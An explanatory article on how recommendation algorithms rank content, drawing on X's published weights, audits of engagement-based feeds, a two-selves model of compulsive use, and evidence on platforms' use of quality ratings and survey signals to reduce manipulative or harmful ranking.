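# How recommendation algorithms can be made less manipulative and harmful

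## How a recommender chooses, and what can be harmful about it

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a person from a very large number and puts them in order. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next song on a streaming service and the products on a shop's front page. They are useful largely because, unlike search engines, they don't need a query, and people can't search for news they haven't heard about. The method goes back to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which recommends to one person what people with similar tastes liked. By 2018, recommendations reportedly drove more than 70% of the time people spent watching YouTube, a company figure quoted in *Beyond Personalization* (Neidhardt, 2026).

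Most large recommenders rank items by predicted engagement, meaning behaviour that a platform can log, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Engagement is quick to measure and brings in advertising revenue, but most complaints about recommenders stem from its use.

### From a billion items to ten

No system could examine a billion posts closely each time somebody opens an app, so recommenders work in stages, using fast, crude methods first and slower ones later. Neidhardt's rough figures are a billion items in the pool, a thousand after the first cut, a hundred after ranking, and about ten on the screen. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), which draws on co-authors who build such systems, describes much the same sequence. It adds an initial step in which moderators and automatic filters remove whatever breaks the platform's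 rules.

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because the company has published much of its code. The feed draws candidate posts from two sources (X, 2026). The first is recent posts from accounts the person follows, and the second is all other posts. To search the second source, one neural network turns the person's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the person's. A larger model then scores each candidate separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch.

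Re-ranking starts from the scored list and compares the items with each other. If one author has several posts in the list, X multiplies the score of the second by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, and later posts by smaller factors, down to a minimum of 0.25. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow by 0.75, and then spreads similar posts apart. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an online walk-through of the code, ranking narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and the person sees 35. The other 15 are spares, because the last safety checks run after ranking and remove some posts.

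### The ranking score

The score in the middle of all this is a weighted sum of predictions:

score(u, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(u, x)

Here u is the person, x is the item, and i stands for any action that the platform tracks, such as liking, replying or reporting. pᵢ(u, x) is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the person will take action i on seeing the item. The platform chooses a weight wᵢ for each action, which is positive if the platform wants more of that action and negative if the action signals displeasure. Σ means adding up the products for all the actions.

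X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. The example below uses three of these weights to show how the sum behaves, with invented probabilities for a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's post mocking a politician the reader supports.

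| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.098 | | 0.273 |

The reader is more likely to like the photo than the jibe, and twenty times more likely to report the jibe than the photo. The jibe still ranks higher, and would even after the 0.75 discount for strangers, because the reader will probably want to answer it. The formula counts all replies the same way, whether angry or warm.

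The weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. X's developers added a note to the code to correct people who, soon after the release, had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. Because a weight reflects both how much the platform cares about an action and how rare the action is, one cannot infer the company's values from the list alone. The weights also change. By December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release, they were −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like.

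Some predictions are about things people do without quite deciding to, such as pausing over a post. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted with approval that the ranking apparently ignored pauses. It argued that ranking by pauses amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". The 2026 code does count them, at 0.004 points per predicted second. In theory, a predicted two-minute pause adds about as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

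Platforms can also add terms to the sum for things other than logged behaviour, such as a rating of the source's credibility or a prediction of how the person would answer a survey question. These are called non-engagement signals, and much of the work on better ranking consists of finding good ones.

### What people do and what they say they want

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. Wants inferred from behaviour are called revealed preferences, as opposed to stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Stray and colleagues give several reasons why behaviour is a poor guide, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. For example, someone who has never seen a good feed may keep clicking through a bad one.

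*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted reliable news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers also had them build a feed for an imaginary person. The interviewees found this feed more satisfying than a version built for engagement, and its sources were better. Because the researchers chose people with a gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, the interviews show how people experience that gap but not how common it is. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a larger study, which surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and found that the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that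 clashed with those values than posts that fitted them.

Platforms should not simply believe what people say they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, compared with 55% to 62% by chance. But the average overlap between their stated interests and the categories they read most was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no category in common and 1 means identical lists. Somebody who ticks "politics" and "science" may also read about football every Monday and be glad they did. People also tend to give survey answers that make them look good.

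### Four different complaints

People who call a recommender harmful may mean different things, and arguments about remedies often go wrong because each side has a different harm in mind.

Sometimes the recommended item itself is harmful. For example, a teenager with an eating disorder may be shown a series of dieting videos that make her condition worse. The same videos might not affect her brother, so even here the harm depends on who is watching, but one can point to a specific video and ask why the system chose it.

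The concern about compulsive use is how much time people spend, even when no single item harms them. Someone might pick up the phone to check the weather and watch cooking clips for forty minutes instead. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who stayed off social media for a while, or set limits on their future screen time, went on to use it less, which suggests that habit and weak self-control account for part of the use. They also point out that researchers have found ordinary television addictive in this sense, even though it is not personalised. Autoplay and endless scrolling may therefore cause some compulsive use, however the items are ranked.

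Changes in beliefs or feelings build up over months. For example, a man might follow the news through a feed that mostly shows supporters of the other party behaving badly. Even if every post is accurate and he spends only ten minutes a day on it, he may think worse of his neighbours by the end of the year. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 people which suggests that X's feed can shift political opinions. Such a shift is not necessarily harmful, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

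Manipulation is influence that works covertly and against the person's own interests, whether a designer intended it or the system learned it. For example, a shopping app might record that a customer buys on impulse after midnight and regrets it later, and its ranking might then move expensive offers to that hour. She sees a list of products but cannot tell why she is seeing these ones at this time. An advertisement that openly promotes a bad purchase is not manipulation under this definition, because it hides nothing, and neither is a default setting that she never notices but that serves her well. Neidhardt, following the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, places influence on a scale from persuasion to nudging, exploitation of weakness and finally manipulation. Persuasion appeals openly to reasons, while manipulation bypasses a person's agency. The border between exploitation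 and manipulation is blurry, and the midnight offers are somewhere near it.

A remedy for one of these harms may not reduce the others. If a platform removes the dieting videos, the forty minutes of cooking clips remain. A timer that ends the session after twenty minutes doesn't change the mix of political posts, and improving that mix doesn't change the timing of the offers. A remedy for one harm can even make another worse. People often propose more variety as a remedy for one-sided news, but Stray and colleagues note that more varied recommendations typically raise engagement, at least up to a point. More variety may therefore also increase the time people spend on the platform.

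### Manipulation without a manipulator

A recommender can manipulate people even when nobody set out to, because nothing in the score requires an intention. In the case of the midnight shopper, engineers train a model on the platform's logs to predict what people will buy. The logs contain a pattern that links this customer, this hour and a purchase, and the model learns it like any other pattern, without accounting for tiredness or regret. Expensive offers then get a higher score after midnight and move up her list. When she buys, the log records the purchase as a success, and the next round of training strengthens the prediction. Her regret the following morning doesn't affect the score unless someone has added a term for it.

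A recommender gives the same score to an item that helps a person and an item that exploits a weakness if both draw the same response. The engineers may never learn which they have promoted, because they see only that sales went up. So even when a company truthfully says it never told its system to exploit anyone, the system may still be doing so.

More worryingly, the system's choices influence the behaviour it later learns from, so in principle it could raise its score by changing what people want instead of serving the wants they have. In simulations that Stray and colleagues cite, optimising for engagement created feedback loops that drove users towards narrower selections. Evidence from real services is more reassuring, at least in news, where personalisation does not seem to give people a less diverse selection than human editors do. Neidhardt interprets current research as suggesting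 that recommenders are more likely to amplify existing preferences than to create new ones. Amplification can still do damage, for example when someone already has a preference for gambling tips.

### How the question arose, and how researchers measure the harm

Public worry about recommenders grew in the late 2010s, when journalists described people who had drifted into far-right politics while following YouTube's recommendations. Stray and colleagues, who cite one such report (Roose, 2019), accept that recommendations were involved in several cases of radicalisation, but add that the same reports mention chat rooms, personal relationships, the users' own searches and their life circumstances. Researchers who then looked for the effect on a large scale generally found that recommenders shift the mix of content towards whatever engages people, but their experiments were too weak to show whether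 this radicalised anyone.

In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon treated recommenders as an early alignment problem, in which an AI system must be made to pursue what people want rather than a convenient proxy for it. They argued that Facebook, YouTube and Netflix use thousands of engineers and the best available machine learning to optimize metrics that are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". Learning to fix this, they also argued, would quickly teach people something about aligning more powerful systems, because recommenders have billions of users and people constantly try to game them.

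Vendrov and Nixon took seriously the objections that success might give the public false confidence in AI generally, that a company able to reduce users' anger could also increase it, and that a half-aligned system might suppress justified anger. Their essay had also blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. In October 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though their main argument, the likely benefit for aligning more powerful systems, did not depend on it much. They also made a very rough estimate, in which Vendrov had very low confidence, of how much users lose to poor recommendations. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on three of these services, so if better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth about a million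 years of healthy life every year.

The 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues has 21 authors from universities, technology companies, the BBC and civil society groups. They asked which values a recommender should serve as well as which harms it should avoid, because an engineer given a rule against false news still has to decide what to show instead. They found mixed evidence on the harms. When researchers paid Americans to leave social media for several weeks, the participants' political views became slightly less polarised. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, two weeks without social media made people's feelings towards other ethnic groups worse, apparently because some users had few chances to meet those groups offline.

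Researchers usually report effects like these in standard deviations so that they can compare results from different questionnaires. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average; on many scales, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of it. One study in the survey followed people over time and linked social media use to a fall in self-reported mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a fall of 1 to 1.6 points, enough to move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Hardly anyone would notice such a change in a friend. But an average fall of one point can mean that everybody lost one point, or that one person in twenty lost twenty points and the rest lost nothing.

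## Measuring what engagement ranking gets wrong

Someone who opens an app and finds ten furious posts cannot tell whether the ranking algorithm promoted them, whether the accounts she follows always write like that, or whether people are reacting to an election the day before. Researchers try to separate these explanations with an algorithmic audit. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) quotes a definition of an audit as repeatedly giving an algorithm inputs, observing the outputs, and inferring how it works inside. To audit a feed, researchers have to name the harm, choose a comparison feed, choose what to measure, and decide how large a difference would matter.

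An audit starts with choosing which harm to measure, because the other choices depend on it. An auditor studying compulsive use needs to know how long people stay and whether they regret it, and can mostly ignore what the posts say, while one studying political hostility has to read them.

### Choosing a comparison feed

A ranking "amplifies" angry posts if it shows people more of them than some other ranking would, so an auditor has to specify that baseline. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* suggests a chronological feed, a random selection of posts, or an earlier version of the same recommender. Comparing a feed with last month's version shows engineers whether their latest change helped, but not whether both versions share a fault. A random selection from a whole platform would consist mostly of posts in languages the reader doesn't know or on subjects that don't interest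 them, so almost any ranking would look good by comparison.

Auditors of X have mostly used the chronological feed as a baseline. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, so it reflects the reader's own choice. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*, this baseline works best on services such as Twitter, Instagram and TikTok, where the followed accounts form a clear set, and less well on Facebook.

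*The Myth of the Algorithm* argues that any baseline like the chronological feed carries the past effects of the system being audited, so it isn't neutral. Suppose a man follows an angry commentator because the ranking kept showing him the commentator's posts. His chronological feed is now angrier too, and an audit that compares the two feeds will miss that part of the ranking's effect.

Auditors also have to decide whose feed to record. Many use sock puppets, which are accounts run by a script that imitates a person. A script has no habits that could affect the result, but ranking algorithms learn from real people. Critics object that without real users, auditors can't separate the algorithm's effect from people's existing preferences. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) prefer "counterfactual feeds", which show what the same real person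 would see at the same moment with and without the algorithm.

### Choosing a measure, and a size that matters

Counting angry posts is the easiest measure, because people or a language model can label thousands of them. Asking users whether they wanted each post takes more work. Attitudes and well-being change slowly, so researchers have to follow people for weeks to measure changes in them. In a Bluesky experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), participants used the network under set conditions for eight weeks.

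These measures can disagree. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. An auditor who measured only clicks and enjoyment would have rated the first kind higher, although users' own later judgements favoured the second.

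A statistical test can't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. With enough users, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. It is better for auditors to set a threshold in advance, in units readers can picture, such as one more hostile post in every ten.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

Measures of what people want can conflict because people are in conflict with themselves. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, but which judges that welfare by their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty crisp bowl, concludes that the guests love crisps, and refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but some of the guests were hoping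 that the host would take the crisps away.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it does not, the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing that the impulsive self may take over. Four numbers describe the situation:

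- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user continues with probability p each time, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each. This gives:

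items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

For example, suppose an item is worth 1.5, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.9. The reflective self then wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform finds increasingly moreish items of the same value.

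| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

A platform that measures only session length would count every change as an improvement until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises use leaves the user with no benefit.

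Suppose the platform had made its items interesting for longer instead, raising q to about 0.929 and leaving p at zero. The user would again see 14 items, but the net benefit would be 7 rather than 1. The two sessions look the same in a log of session lengths. An independent browser add-on that re-ranked the feed using only people's behaviour would have the same problem, even though its makers earn nothing from advertising.

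An item that grabs people may also be better, so it doesn't follow that platforms should remove everything moreish. If the value of an item rises from 1.5 towards 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1, the net benefit peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and the user sees 11 items. Use keeps growing to about 18.6 items, where the net benefit is again zero. Use and benefit can also diverge even when users aren't acting on impulse, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

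A platform can tell these cases apart if it collects data besides session lengths. It could ask people how much they had meant to watch. In the example, an answer of 10 from someone who watched 14 would reveal the problem. It could count how many people visit at all, since a feed that is harder to stop watching drives away people with better things to do while the rest stay longer. It could also put a break in the feed and see who leaves, because a break gives people who were merely hooked a chance to stop, while those who still want more will carry on.

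The model leaves out habit, since tastes in it never change. It also assumes, by choice rather than from evidence, that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones.

### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap between use and approval in a real feed. Earlier researchers had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that might only mean that people follow emotional accounts. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one addresses that problem, but it doesn't show whether people want what the algorithm promotes. They may want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them, in which case the algorithm is helping them. Milli and her co-authors therefore asked people whether they wanted these posts.

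Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online panel in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that participant followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. They judged what emotions each tweet's author expressed, what they felt themselves, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They also checked the judgements about content against labels from GPT-4, a language model, which showed the same pattern.

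Anger stood out most. Tweets the algorithm chose expressed more of it than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. Anger was already common among political tweets in the chronological feed, where 52% expressed it, but the share was 62% among those the algorithm chose. The share expressing hostility towards the other political side was 46% among the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 38% in the chronological feed.

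After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. They also felt more of every emotion the survey covered, though happiness rose only a little. The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep whatever brings people back.

Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The two-selves model would predict this pattern for a moreish feed, although wanting to see a tweet is not the same as benefiting from it.

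The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas someone scrolling would skip most of them. But other researchers have found similar results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists audits in which the ranked timeline favoured toxic, emotional, political and low-credibility posts.

Efstratiou and colleagues later used the same data to study which accounts gained visibility. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility and left-leaning ones lost it, but the right's advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating the posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared the account, and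 what kind of verification badge it had. An audit that looked only at party labels could have mistaken the promotion of agitating posts and accounts Musk engaged with for partisan bias. Even this analysis relies on correlations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) points out that studying a system's outputs can show how it behaves but not why.

### Ranking the same tweets by what people asked for

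Milli and her co-authors also tried ranking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated by whether the person wanted to see more like them. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person did, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

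Nearly all of the fall in partisanship, however, came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while the share of tweets attacking their opponents stayed about the same. The new feed also made no significant difference to how participants felt about either side. Twitter's algorithm showed people angry tweets, but it also showed them more from their opponents than the chronological feed did, at 16% of political tweets compared with 11%.

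Asking people what they want may still be a useful way to rank posts, despite this result. The pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so it may not have included civil tweets from the other side for participants who would have welcomed them. The researchers also tested a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without political hostility. The feed then contained far less hostility and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. Some platforms already use survey answers in their rankings, but engagement still counts for most of the score.

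### Which kinds of engagement pull against people's values

Clicks, likes and replies may not be equally misleading. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 American X users discussed earlier. In September and October 2024, the participants, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party, installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their feed of followed accounts. They also answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

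They then compared these results with each person's own ordering of the values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The posts of followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' values, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

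The comparison appears to use one set of promoted values for the whole sample. X favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and held back posts about caring and dependability. If so, the negative correlation means that the feed promoted values that these users tended to rank low. This is a weaker finding than popular accounts suggest, which is that X works out what each person hates and serves it to them. The result also covers only posts from followed accounts, not the strangers' posts that X mixes in.

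The part about engagement is more useful to anyone designing a ranking. The table shows how closely people's own values matched those in the posts they liked, shared or answered.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and share posts they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, yet in 2023 Twitter's ranking counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and in X's August 2026 weights the ratio was still ten. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a user replies to a post that offends her, the system learns that she replies to such posts, and it shows her more of them. This may happen to Democrats more often because more of what they see on X clashes with their values.

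The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers did not test it experimentally, and the evidence about replies is limited. The data on participants' own behaviour covers 961 actions by 149 people over 24 hours, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. Rare actions get large weights anyway, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that replies dominate the ranking.

Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote after the study appeared that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he added that X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the study identified a real fault that X had already reduced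 before the study was published.

Ranking by values would produce a very different feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ordered posts by users' chosen values and found almost no relation to the engagement order, with an average of 0.06 on a similar scale from −1 to 1. The values-based feed would not necessarily be better, though. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers that show people only what matches their values, which is similar to the side effect in Milli's re-ranked feed.

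### What a snapshot leaves out

Both audits recorded feeds over a few weeks and collected little information about what happened elsewhere. Milli's participants reported their feelings about political opponents just after reading a tweet. Nobody measured whether the tweets later affected how they voted or treated relatives from the other party, and any hostility may have faded within hours. Averages over ten tweets could also miss the effect of a single post that someone remembers for a year.

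The effect might be larger or smaller over a longer period. Writers who see that anger gets attention may write angrier posts, which would make the chronological feed angrier too, so comparing the two feeds would understate the damage. But researchers who switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for up to three months found no significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. That experiment could not capture changes in what people write either, because nearly everyone else stayed on the ordinary feed.

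Results from X may not hold for other platforms, or even for X a year later. In 2025 the company built its own language model, Grok, into the ranking, so Milli's results come from a system that no longer exists. TikTok ranked videos partly by how long it expected people to watch them, according to a 2021 press report that Milli and her co-authors cite. If angry replies are the main problem on X, an app that relies more on watch time could have a different one, and auditors would have to study that app to find it.

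## Changing what the system optimises

A platform whose feed shows people posts they would rather not see could rank posts somewhat less by engagement and more by other measures. Most large platforms already do this a little. However, the companies have a stronger case for using engagement than their critics usually acknowledge.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

The main reason is retention, or how many people keep coming back. A company can measure how its ranking affects retention by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on a different feed and comparing them with everyone else. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that groups with an engagement-ranked feed typically have 1% to 9% more daily users in the long run than groups with a chronological feed, and spend 10% to 99% more time on the service.

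Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the public evidence for this and for the alternatives in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop of academics and staff from seven platforms, and it draws heavily on documents leaked from Facebook. Twitter users who stayed on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In the three-month experiment described earlier, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A Facebook test in 2018 found a drop of only 3%, but the test lasted ten days and the drop was still growing at the end.

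Engagement doesn't explain the whole effect, because the ranked feeds in these experiments also included checks on quality. But each experiment moved only a small share of users to a chronological feed. If everyone switched, writers would get fewer likes and replies, some would stop posting, and readers would have less reason to return. Cunningham therefore expects a full switch to cause a larger loss than the one measured in these experiments. Platforms will also give up a little retention among readers in exchange for more likes and comments, because these encourage writers to keep posting.

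Retention is good for the company, but it may also show that people value the service. Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's authors, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. The two-selves model partly supports this argument, because in that model a feed that only hooks people eventually drives them away. But people can also return out of habit, as smokers return to cigarettes for decades.

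So retention is a better target than session length, but it is still imperfect and very hard to optimise directly. Nobody can observe how much one post contributed to a user's decision to open the app next month, after she has seen several thousand others. Experiments that vary the weights have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations. Companies have plenty of records of ordinary use, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways, so the comments may not be what brings them back.

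Companies therefore work with a chain of substitute measures. Cunningham and his co-authors describe how a company may aim for more active users, while a team has a target that it measures against a holdout group over six to twelve months. Engineers decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, often by counting clicks and views, and the ranking formula itself includes predicted clicks. "Maximising engagement" could refer to any of these levels, and a company can sincerely care about retention while its formula rewards clicks.

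### Choosing better kinds of engagement

The smallest change a platform can make is to keep ranking by users' behaviour but reward different behaviour. YouTube's own account of its recommendations describes a tennis fan who clicks on videos that seem to promise Wimbledon highlights, but each time finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company began counting how long people watched as well as what they clicked. Views fell by 20% immediately, but retention rose in the long run.

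People at the 2024 workshop had noticed a similar pattern elsewhere. Actions that take time, effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to be better signs than a quick like that somebody would return.

Facebook had followed similar reasoning in 2018, when it began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a measure that favoured posts likely to start conversations. Leaked results of the company's tests showed little benefit to users. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with a holdout group, which did not get the change. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and those who had gone six months without it.

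These tests could also have missed some harm. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix many publishers had complained to the company that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. People in the holdout could read those articles too, so comparing them with other users would not reveal this harm.

Facebook partly reversed course in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they ranked political and health posts differently from the rest. People often comment on politics to argue, so the general rule about effortful actions may hold for retention but still lead to worse political posts.

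### Rating the quality of items

A platform can also score items on qualities that don't depend on who sees them, such as whether a headline misleads or a site is full of advertisements. YouTube pays people around the world to judge videos and channels by published guidelines, which cover the speaker's reputation and whether a video delivers what it promises, among other things. It then trains a model to predict their judgements for every video. Facebook has also used cruder signals, such as how many visitors a website gets from outside Facebook.

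Cunningham explains that engagement and quality often conflict because people react to a headline before they know whether the story is any good. Shoppers who could judge apples only by their looks would similarly end up with pretty, tasteless ones. This benefits dishonest publishers, who can pick the most clickable headline of all, while honest publishers pick only from those that are true. The headlines with the most clicks are therefore disproportionately false. Readers learn to be a little sceptical, but they keep clicking because an intriguing headline is sometimes true.

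When Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the material. But such analyses can exaggerate the conflict between quality and engagement. A ranking that already penalises poor quality hides posts that are both dull and misleading, so nearly all the misleading posts people see are engaging. Quality and engagement could then look opposed even if they were unrelated among all available posts.

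Experiments that add or remove quality scores are more informative. Facebook removed many of these scores from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and had more than recovered after three months. People apparently take time to notice that a feed has become better or worse.

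Cunningham also works out how much weight a second signal deserves if the platform cares only about retention. Give each post three numbers on a common scale: its predicted engagement e, its quality q, and r, the amount by which seeing it makes a person more likely to return. If the three follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities), the best estimate of r is:

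expected r = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ is the correlation between engagement and retention, ρ_q is the correlation between quality and retention, and γ is the correlation between engagement and quality.

Suppose ρₑ is 0.3, quality has no correlation with retention, and γ is −0.3. The term that multiplies q is then 0 − (−0.3 × 0.3), or 0.09, so quality should still get a positive weight. If two posts are equally engaging, the better one does more to bring people back. Quality looked unrelated to retention only because good posts tend to be less engaging.

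The same formula can give no weight to a signal that looks promising. If the answers to a survey question have a correlation of 0.18 with retention and 0.6 with engagement, their term is 0.18 − 0.6 × 0.3, which is zero. The answers predict who will return, but only because they repeat information already in the clicks. To learn something from a survey, a platform needs a question whose answers sometimes differ from what people's behaviour suggests.

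Quality ratings also raise the problem of who decides what counts as quality. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* quotes a journalist who thought that journalists' own confusion about standards and definitions had "travelled downstream to platforms". Companies dislike judging quality themselves. Cunningham reports that in 2020 Facebook told its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of what users preferred. Some platforms have looked at who engages with a post as a less controversial sign of quality, because posts that appeal to people with different political views tend to be better.

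### Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

Asking people about particular posts lets a company use its users' judgement instead of its own. In January 2017, according to Arab News, YouTube began to promote videos that it predicted people would rank among the best they had watched recently. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

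Hardly anyone has rated any given video, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it does get and uses it to predict how every viewer would answer. It keeps some answers out of the training to check the predictions against them. The predicted answer can then go into the ranking score in the same way as a predicted like. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's version of the formula:

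new score = old score + Σᵢ wᵢ × p(survey answer i)

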